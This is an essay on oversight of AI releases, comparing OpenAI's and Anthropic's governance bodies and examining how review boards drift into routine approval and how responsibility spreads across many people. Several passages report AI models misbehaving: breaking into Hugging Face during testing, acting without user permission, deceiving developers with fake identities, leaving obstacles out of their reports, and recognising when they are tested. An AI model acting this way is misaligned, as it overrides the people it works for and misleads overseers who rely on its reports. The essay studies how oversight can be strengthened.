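Two directors without seats on the company's board are better than one, though the others can still outvote them. Directors who sit on both boards have the advantage of hearing about the company's plans early, but Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The written rule on resources is unusually good. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone helps the committee full-time, and the committee's members are all part-time directors. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the restructuring envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.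 A few part-time directors seem unlikely to manage such a role at a company of OpenAI's size without their own staff.

A release review can also come too late. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing, before there was a release to halt. The committee's remit includes model development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

### The trust and the founders at Anthropic

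At Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, the independent body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, the trust's trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, in practice four of seven.

The founders' 50.1 per cent of the general vote comes from a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven of them own. It also counts in electing the other three directors. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 per cent, so they cannot outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split in the public's votes. Any four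 founders who agree can therefore fill those three board seats and win almost any ordinary shareholder vote. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

The trust's majority on the board is less secure than this division of power with shareholders suggests. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and pass the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The Reuters story *Who controls powerful AI?*, carried by KSL, reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee.

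If the founders and the employees unite against the trust, it can count on only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes from the prospectus that together they can overrule the trust. If the fourth seat were empty, the directors could split three to three. Under the certificate of incorporation in force before the share sale, the chief executive generally broke ties on the board, as loops found. If Anthropic has kept that rule, Dario Amodei would decide.

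A director in one of the trust's seats resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant when the company filed its prospectus at the end of October. For about five months, the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. Its publicly known uses of power are all appointments, including those of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.

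It is also uncertain how easily others could change or dissolve the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust could elect a board majority, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic had not published. But loops later found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders do this without the trust's consent. Any such power would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

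None of this settles who decides whether Anthropic releases a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to contain an "explicit mandate" to defer to the board on such a decision. Without such a rule, management presumably keeps the decision until the directors claim it. The company may assign the decision in its internal policies, but management can usually rewrite a policy much more easily than a charter.

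The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so they would be natural people to claim the decision. To stop a release, the trustees themselves would have to hear about it in time, persuade or replace the directors they elected, and then rely on those directors to instruct Amodei. That could take weeks, much longer than the afternoon needed for a launch. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and extending that duty to major releases would at least give the trustees time to act.

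Even directors who have time to act need a reason to refuse. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, whereas OpenAI's must disregard money when safety is at stake. Legal experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said this gives Anthropic wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Public benefit corporation status still helps cautious directors by giving them more freedom to refuse, but it doesn't require them to use it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the contrasting example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties to shareholders if they had turned down Musk's very high offer because they thought him unfit to own the company.

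On paper, OpenAI's structure protects better against one dangerous release, because its committee can stop it directly. Anthropic's may protect better against a slow change in the company's priorities, because trustees who do not profit from its growth can replace most of the directors. This assumes that the trustees use that power and fill their seats.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

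The directors had the legal authority to remove a chief executive, but they lost because they could not make anyone stay and work for the next one. An AI lab without its researchers is not worth much, even to a nonprofit that only wants to guide it. Investors and business partners can apply similar pressure without any votes, by withholding the money or computers that a company will need next year. Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic's stock that normally has no votes, but offending them would still hurt the company.

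The case is weaker evidence than it seems that no safety body can withstand a popular executive. People still dispute what drove the dismissal, but an independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted it, not concerns about AI safety. So the board removed the most prominent person in the company and gave a reason that employees could not check, rather than holding back a product because of a danger it could describe.

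A narrower refusal might have met less resistance. If the directors had postponed one model by a month and shown the staff a worrying test result, most employees would have lost little and could have judged the reason for themselves. Kolter's two delays, which met no resistance, fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the committee asks only for delays that management would accept anyway. Seeing what happened when the committee asked for a delay that management openly opposed would show which explanation is right.

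Anthropic's rule on the designated director lets employees vote, instead of threatening to leave, if the trust and the founders disagree over that seat. This makes a revolt less likely, and a vote may well be better than a walkout. But the rule also gives employees some of the trust's power. Employees of AI companies often own stock, and the trust exists partly to counterbalance the interests of stockholders.

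### When independent members are wrong

The 2023 crisis also supports a different objection, that independent members know less than managers and may use strong powers badly. Both points are often true. Someone who spends two days a month on a company will misread some test results, and every safe product they block is a loss to the people who would have used it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the harms. Suppose an independent body reviews 100 releases, ten of them dangerous. It stops five of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops nine of the 90 safe ones. If each wrongful stop does one unit of damage, the body does nine units of damage and prevents five dangerous releases, so it is worth having if each dangerous release would do more than 1.8 units. A coding agent that can break into hospitals could exceed that figure many times over, while a tool that suggests film titles might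 never reach it.

If the body can only delay releases, not refuse them, and a delay does a tenth as much damage as a refusal, the nine mistakes do 0.9 of damage in total. The body is then worth having if a dangerous release would do more than 0.18 of damage. This holds only if the delay is long enough for someone to confirm the danger, and someone then changes or stops the release.

Managers know more about a model than independent members do, but knowing that it is dangerous prevents harm only if they are willing to hold it back, and their bonuses may depend on the launch. It is usually easier to give an independent member better information than to remove a manager's interest in the outcome. The objection that independent members know too little is strongest when their body can refuse a release but has no staff, no auditor reporting to it and no right to order a test.

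Larkfield could limit the damage from mistakes by letting its review group hold a product for 30 days on a majority vote, with written reasons. A longer hold would need the directors' agreement. A mistaken objection would delay the product by a month at most, unless the directors agreed with it. A member with a well-founded suspicion would have time to get the full-day tests done before anyone had to decide whether to refuse.

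## How review becomes routine approval, and how to detect it

The right to hold a product for 30 days is no use to Larkfield if its reviewers never become suspicious. Reviewers can approve everything even when nobody has captured or frightened them. They may have too many files, get them too late, or have gone so long without finding a serious defect that they no longer expect one.

### Too many files, too late

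Suppose Larkfield has grown, and its five reviewers now receive 500 proposals a year, from new models down to small changes in how Tern handles customers' code. If two reviewers read each proposal, each reviewer reads 200 a year. A reviewer who can spare one day a week has a little under two hours for each proposal. If the number of proposals doubles and the group stays the same size, the time falls to under one hour, although nobody at Larkfield has decided that reviews should be shallower.

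In interviews between July and September 2023, Hadley and colleagues heard about boards that had found sensible ways to save time. Two interviewees at companies with boards of 12 or more people said that subcommittees of three or four did the reviews. Four described boards whose members mostly read documents separately and met only as needed. One board had required developers to present their reports in person, but stopped because coordinating everybody's calendars was too much work. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee had trouble getting timely contributions from them because their main jobs came first.

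An easily missed drawback of these savings is that some questions may never get asked. At Larkfield, a member learned about the one-hour limit on Tern's tests by asking a question in a meeting. Someone reading the summary alone at the end of the day might have wondered about the time limit and moved on to the next file.

Late referral makes refusal more expensive. Suppose identity checks for Tern would cost Larkfield 1 unit to add in January and 10 in May, after the company has announced a launch date. The checks would prevent an attack that does 50 units of damage. A reviewer who weighs the cost against the expected damage should ask for the checks in January if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent, but in May only if it is above 20 per cent. A reviewer who accepts a 10 per cent risk in May may be conscientious, and would have asked for the checks if the group had heard about the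 product in January.

Several of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed wanted boards to be involved from the planning stage. One described a health-care process that can take more than a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Reviewers there get many chances to ask for changes while they are easy to make. A frontier lab that expects to replace its model within months could not wait that long, but it could show reviewers its plans before it sets a release date.

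### Approval as the easy answer

If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write a page to refuse, some doubtful proposals will get through because the reviewer is tired. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. The task was labelling, which is much simpler than a release decision, but objecting in a product review also takes much more extra work.

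Colleagues add to the pressure. Of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, 13 named the tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge, and seven said that people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. A reviewer who refuses a project disappoints a colleague right away, but may never hear about it if a mistaken approval hurts a stranger a year later. The default matters most when reviewers don't act. If silence counts as consent after ten days, an overworked group approves whatever it doesn't reach. If every launch needs a signature, the same group causes delays, which give product teams a reason to ask for more reviewers.

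### Defects that almost never appear

Suppose 25 of Larkfield's 500 proposals have a defect serious enough that the group should stop them. A member who reads 200 files a year will see about ten of these among 190 sound ones.

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools when few images contained one than when half did. They had learned that most images contained no tool, so they gave up sooner.

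Reading a safety file is different from searching a picture, so that effect may not be the same size here. But reviewers also learn from experience that approval is usually right. Someone who approves all 500 proposals unread will be right 95 per cent of the time, and will get very little feedback about the other 5 per cent if the harm comes late or falls on people outside the company.

### Deference to a machine

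A busy reviewer may ask a language model to read a 300-page file and recommend a verdict. The reviewer is then checking the recommendation more than the product. Many governments rely on people to catch the errors of such systems. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. Green also worries that requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to defend, because officials can point to the person assigned to check it. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

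Later experiments support the doubt about people's abilities. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI advice, or with racially neutral advice, they picked candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

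Expertise and training do not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, along with a language model's advice, to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient could have ordered another test.

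Deferring to a model is often reasonable. If a model finds 22 of Larkfield's 25 defective proposals and an unaided reviewer would find 15, the reviewer should usually trust the model. But the reviewer is then useful mainly for catching the three that the model misses. A reviewer who always follows the model's recommendation will miss those too, so Larkfield would be paying for a review that finds no additional defects.

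The health insurer Cigna is an extreme case, in which reviewers routinely denied claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

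Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software did simple sorting for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody lost care. Both points may be true, although patients can still be billed when a claim is denied. Simple sorting may be the right way to handle cheap claims. But nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's result.

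A body without the power to refuse has less reason to read carefully, because even a correct objection may change nothing. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, one of the boards without decision power met only quarterly. Such boards can still give good advice, but busy members may understandably read more urgent files first.

### What an approval rate hides

Directors who worry that a review board has become a rubber stamp may start by checking its approval rate, which can be the same for a careful board and a careless one. Suppose Larkfield's board receives 500 proposals, 25 of them defective. A careful board stops 20 of the defective proposals and, by mistake, 10 sound ones. A careless board that wants to look strict also stops 30 proposals but picks them at random, so on average it catches only 1.5 of the defective ones.

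| Of 500 proposals | Careful board | Careless board (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective and stopped | 20 | 1.5 |
| Sound but stopped | 10 | 28.5 |
| Defective but approved | 5 | 23.5 |
| Sound and approved | 465 | 446.5 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 94% |

Both boards approve 94 per cent of proposals. About 1 per cent of the proposals approved by the careful board are defective, compared with 5 per cent for the careless board. Since 5 per cent of all proposals were defective before review, a customer learns nothing from the careless board's approval about whether a proposal is defective.

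The share of correct decisions is not a much better measure. The careful board is right about 485 proposals, or 97 per cent. A board that approves everything unread is right about 475, or 95 per cent, which is more than the board that refuses at random. Directors who looked only at accuracy might conclude that careful review was hardly worth paying for, although it prevents 20 defective launches.

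A very good board may even have a higher approval rate than a mediocre one. If product teams expect the board to find problems, they might withdraw 15 of the 25 defective proposals before review. The board would then see 485 proposals, 10 of them defective. If it stopped eight of those and the same 10 sound ones, it would approve 96 per cent. The approval rate would have risen because the board deterred defective proposals, but to an outsider the board would seem to have become more lenient.

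The numbers that boards collect rarely show whether review has become routine approval. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, one health-care board counted approvals and the issues it caught before deployment, another counted registered tools and completed reviews, and a finance board counted overdue findings. No interviewee could name a threshold for success. The number of issues caught is the most useful of these figures, but it leaves out the issues missed, and a board can raise it by reporting trivial ones. Two interviewees wanted to start tracking the mistakes that review had caught.

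Better measurement would help the reviewers too. One interviewee said that responsible-AI teams were often among the first to lose their jobs, because they looked unproductive by measures designed for programmers.

The interviews are good evidence of how boards work and what they count, because the interviewees had dealt with AI governance themselves. Hadley and colleagues interviewed about half of the 35 people they contacted and did not check any board's decisions against what happened afterwards, so the interviews can't show how often boards approved something they should have stopped. The study also doesn't compare boards with heavy and light workloads, so the claim that overload leads to routine approval rests on arithmetic and on experiments in other settings.

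### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks like evidence against routine approval, at least at one frontier lab. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, shortly before a planned October launch (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concern. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Ray adds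 that the company saw high levels of deception.

It is less clear who made the decision, which formally belonged to Altman or a delegate. Neither the Associated Press nor *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether Zico Kolter's committee intervened. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, praised the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

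The refusal could hurt OpenAI's business. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thought it unlikely that calling the model too dangerous was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the article to lower expectations for the conference. That could explain the timing of the news, but OpenAI would hardly have cancelled a model just to make the conference go well.

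OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults. On 26 October it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra with sections on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal, and covered the next Astra model the company released.

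GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card highlights discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI seems to have repaired most of the decline before selling the next version. This is better evidence of a working review than the refusal alone, because the product changed.

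The repair was incomplete. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This matters because OpenAI had held back the model's predecessor partly for deception. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that such tests become more misleading over time, so unchanged scores mean the company is losing ground. OpenAI may have weighed all this carefully and judged the release worthwhile, but it's impossible to tell from the published scores whether anyone inside argued for waiting longer.

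Comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard if the previous model was poor, because a company could keep every new model level with the last one and still be selling something it should not. On the day OpenAI confirmed its refusal, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson relates that in simulations the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and had created fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

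The example of the 500 proposals shows roughly how much we can learn from a single refusal. The careful board and the careless board each refuse 30 proposals, so a refusal alone doesn't distinguish them. But 20 of the careful board's refusals are of defective proposals, compared with an average of 1.5 of the careless board's. A justified refusal is therefore about 13 times as likely to come from the careful board. OpenAI's own tests had found specific faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is very hard to believe that the company refuses at random or approves everything.

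The doubt about Kolter's two delays applies here too, because management may already have been inclined to wait. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Even a weak review process would probably have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra in those circumstances. To judge how strong the process was, outsiders would need to know about the models OpenAI approved in the same period, especially any that its researchers had wanted to stop.

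### Seeded cases

An organisation can find out how many defects its reviewers miss by planting some. Airports do this by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. At Larkfield, the internal auditor could prepare 20 proposals, each with a known serious defect, and mix them in with the 500 real ones sent to the review group over a year. One might report results from an older version of the model, and another might leave out a time limit, as the Tern file did. The auditor would keep a sealed list of the planted proposals, and the engineers who control launches would check it so that a planted proposal can't go live if the group approves it.

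Suppose the group stops 16 of the 20. The best estimate of its detection rate is 80 per cent, but with so few cases, luck strongly affects the result. The 95 per cent interval, using Wilson's method, runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. Larkfield can't tell from this whether its group misses one defect in twelve or two in five. If the group caught 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to 71–87 per cent.

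Even 20 cases are enough for a company that only wants to know whether anybody is reading the files. A board that refuses 6 per cent of proposals at random would catch one or two of the 20, and would catch five or more in fewer than one in a hundred such tests.

The same report has to include the group's refusals of sound proposals, because a group that refused everything would catch all 20 seeds but stop the company from doing anything useful. Larkfield could also submit some proposals that experts have thoroughly checked and found sound, and count how many the group refuses.

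Seeding also makes defects more common. With 20 seeds, 45 of the 520 proposals are defective, almost 9 per cent instead of 5, and reviewers know that the next file might be a test, so they may well read more carefully. This benefits Larkfield, but the measured rate then describes reviewers who expect tests, and the rate may fall if the tests stop.

Reviewers may also learn to spot the seeds, for example because the auditor writes in a different style from the product teams, invents a product that nobody at the company has heard of, or sends every seed in the last week of a quarter. Suppose the group catches only 40 per cent of real defects, but recognises half of the seeds and stops all of those. If it caught 40 per cent of the other half, its measured rate would be 70 per cent, and the directors would overestimate how many real defects it catches.

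Larkfield can make seeds harder to recognise by building them from old proposals that had real defects and having a real product team submit them. It should then check the disguise, for example by having the auditor ask a few experienced people from outside the group to tell seeds from real proposals by features other than the defect, such as style and timing. If they do no better than chance, the reviewers probably can't tell them apart either. The team that submits a seed must also keep it secret, which may be the hardest part in a small company.

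A high score on the seeds shows that the members read and understand their files instead of approving them automatically. But seeds can only contain defects that somebody has thought of, so a group that catches every missing time limit could still overlook a danger that is new to the whole field.

The method suits a bank or hospital with hundreds of similar tools better than a frontier lab reviewing its flagship release. Everyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would presumably know whether a new frontier model existed, so an imaginary one in the queue would not fool them. A lab could instead alter one result in the file for a real model and reveal the change before the group votes. This would test whether members read closely, but it would take up their time during an important decision and could do serious harm if somebody forgot to reverse the alteration. Rehearsals using the files of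 past models would be safer, though members would know they were rehearsing.

### Second readings, time limits and written reasons

A blind second review uses real proposals, so reviewers have no fake ones to spot. Larkfield could pick 47 of the 470 approved proposals at random and give the files to reviewers who don't know the first verdict. Hiding the verdict matters because people tend to agree with a decision someone has already made.

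Suppose the second reviewers catch 80 per cent of defects. They would find nothing in about two-thirds of such samples if the careful board did the first review, and in about 15 per cent if the careless board did. A clean sample is therefore mildly reassuring, while finding two or three defects would be alarming. But second reviewers who rely on the same misleading summary as the first may make the same mistake, so at least some of them need access to the original test results.

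A minimum review time would have prevented 1.2-second decisions at Cigna and is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can easily evade it by leaving the file open without reading it. The minimum should depend on the risk. An interviewee from finance told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. Making every trivial change wait a week would mostly make product teams resent the group. For a serious product like Tern, requiring the file to arrive ten working days before the meeting would probably do more good than setting how long each member must look at it.

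If members must write as much to approve a product as to refuse it, they have less reason to approve it just because they are tired. The auditor can also tell from specific reasons which members have read the file.

Requirements like this tend to grow, as they have in American administrative law. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that courts that could not judge the substance of expert decisions checked the procedure instead, and that agencies responded with defensive documentation. One revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change a single number and produced a 200-page preamble, although the law required only a "concise general statement". A review group could also end up writing long reasons that protect its members and that nobody reads. Language models make this more tempting, because they can write a plausible page about any file in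 seconds. Larkfield might do better to limit the reasons to half a page and require each member to name the result that worried them most.

Assigned dissent gives one member the job of arguing for refusal. It helps most where an objection would otherwise look disloyal, since everyone knows the dissenter was assigned to object. For the same reason, the others may not take the argument seriously, and a dissenter who has to object to all 500 proposals will soon do so by routine. Larkfield could reserve the role for its riskiest 20 or 30 proposals, rotate it, and give the dissenter time and machine access to run one test of their own choosing. For Tern, the dissenter might have chosen the full-day test, which would have given the other members a new result to explain.

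## What happens to responsibility when many people share a decision

One of the five members of Larkfield's group is assigned to argue against Tern and knows that nobody else will do it. The other four have no such assignment, and each may leave the hard reading to a colleague. If Tern later causes harm, Larkfield may also struggle to establish which of the five should answer for approving it. Both problems come from diffusion of responsibility, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

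### Many hands

After the attack on the hospital supplier, Larkfield's directors want to know who was responsible. Testers chose the 40 tasks used to measure Tern's abilities. Five reviewers approved the limited release, other employees checked the attacker's identity and found nothing wrong, and engineers built the monitoring that missed the attack. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without somebody else's contribution.

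In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a shared decision the problem of many hands. Thompson thought it simplistic to blame the most senior person, who may have known nothing. Blaming the whole organisation is no better, because it treats an employee who objected the same as one who hid the evidence. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

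The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisited it for machine learning, where more people contribute to a system. Some decide what the system should predict, others collect the data, others choose and train a model, and others monitor it in use. Many teams start from a model that another company trained. If the maker never specified what the model was suitable for and the buyer used it for something unusual, each can blame the other.

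Expected errors also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. When it misses a tumour, the developers can say that this was one of the 6 per cent of cases it was expected to get wrong. But somebody decided that this error rate was acceptable for patients, and an accountability body can ask that person why.

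Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge. That seems right for Larkfield, where everyone except the attacker works for one company and the directors can order them to explain what they did. It is less reassuring when the harm traces back to a supplier that has no duty to answer.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

An organisation can also find somebody to blame too quickly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. Elish compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the system's reputation.

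Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room did not show the operators directly how much cooling water they had, so they judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

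News reports blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they took most of the blame when other people had decided what they could see and do.

Something similar may have happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish chose such cases to illustrate the idea of a moral crumple zone, so they do not show how common these zones are.

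At Larkfield, the most likely crumple zone is the analyst who was on duty when the attack began and dismissed an alert. If 300 false alerts had arrived that night, the manager who decided to employ one analyst instead of three probably had more control over the outcome than the analyst did. But an investigator will find the analyst first, because the manager made that decision months earlier in a budget meeting.

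People can also blame the model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that when people say a model has "gone rogue", the model takes the blame in place of those who supplied its data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set its limits. A model cannot face consequences, so an explanation that stops at the model leaves nobody accountable. That explanation may still be accurate about the cause. If a model does something that none of its makers could reasonably have expected, investigators will learn more by asking who gave it internet access than who wrote its training data.

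### How much responsibility one vote carries

Some of the people who shared a decision could have stopped it alone, and others could not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern offer a way to measure the difference. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

In a vote, k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before a given person's vote became decisive. Anyone who did not help cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0.

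A board of seven that decides by majority needs four votes to approve a product. After a 7–0 approval, three other members would have to switch before an approver could block the product by switching too, so k is 3 and each approver's degree of responsibility is 1/4. After a 4–3 approval, any of the four approvers could have blocked the product alone, so k is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1.

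| Vote | k | Each approver's degree | Total for all approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| 6–1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 5–2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 4–3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The totals are not 1 because the degrees are not shares of a fixed amount of responsibility. After a 4–3 vote, each of the four members who approved the product could have stopped it, and this is still true even though the other three in the majority could have too. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". A company can therefore name one person to answer for a decision without reducing anyone else's responsibility.

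Responsibility depends as much on the voting rule as on the vote count. If any member of the board can veto a product, each of the seven approvers has a degree of responsibility of 1 after a 7–0 vote, because each could have stopped it alone. Members can more easily claim that their vote made no difference when the board decides by majority.

However, the measure can assign a member less responsibility for a vote because they persuaded others to join them. Suppose a member has three allies and persuades the other three members to approve as well, turning a 4–3 vote into a 7–0 vote. The member's degree of responsibility for the vote falls from 1 to 1/4, although most people would say that the member did more to bring about the approval by persuading the others. An investigator could count the persuasion as a separate action, but only if they knew about it.

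Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what a person knew. They describe a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If they all think every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear when they fired.

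The same calculation works for a board. A member who expects a 7–0 vote and puts the chance of harm at 4 per cent has a degree of blame of 0.04 × 1/4, or 0.01. If the file would have convinced a careful reader that the chance was 60 per cent, the figure based on that reader's estimate is 0.15. Chockler and Halpern leave open which estimate to use, and lawyers argue over similar choices in court. An accountability body should use the careful reader's estimate, because otherwise members could avoid blame by not opening the file.

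Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility, though they say that both matter for moral judgement. Under their definition, a member who approved Tern after studying it for a week has the same degree of responsibility as one who approved it to protect a bonus, or one who had good reason to think that customers would otherwise buy a more dangerous product.

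The measure is more useful for deciding whom to investigate. If a board approved a proposal 7–0 but would have refused it with a complete file, the person who left out the crucial test result has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each of the seven approvers has 1/4. Investigators who interviewed only the voters would miss the person whose conduct made the most difference.

Engineers usually want to avoid concentrating responsibility in one place, whereas an accountability body wants to find it there. Chockler and Halpern point out that no single component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the result. If a company designs its reviews so that no one person's mistake can cause a disaster, it will often find that a disaster can't be attributed to any one person.

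### When people expect not to matter

Feeling that their own choice is less likely to decide the outcome can change what people do, as well as how much blame they deserve. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 people, mostly students, a choice between taking €10 and saving a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be gassed. The mice were surplus, and the laboratory would have killed them anyway, but the participants learned this only later.

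When people decided alone whether to take money in exchange for the death of one mouse, 46.0 per cent took it. Others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if any member took the money. In those groups, 58.6 per cent of members took it, and every mouse died. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money.

The participants reported those beliefs after choosing, so some may have been excusing their choice. But uninvolved spectators made very similar predictions, and Falk and colleagues found the same difference between groups and individuals when they replaced the mice with a donation to a children's cancer charity. They also quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses, on the same reasoning. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another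 CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

On a board that decides by majority, members can excuse an approval by saying that their own vote would not have changed the result. A reviewer who expects the other six to approve gains nothing by refusing and may annoy a colleague. The excuse is much weaker where each member has a veto, because one refusal is enough to block approval. But the most nervous member would then decide every case. Letting any one member demand a further test would have much smaller drawbacks.

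### Waiting for somebody else to look

One person is usually enough to find a flaw in a file, though voting requires several. If one of Larkfield's reviewers spends a weekend rerunning a suspicious test, all five benefit from the answer. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this kind of situation as a simple game, the volunteer's dilemma, which *Let George Do It* also describes.

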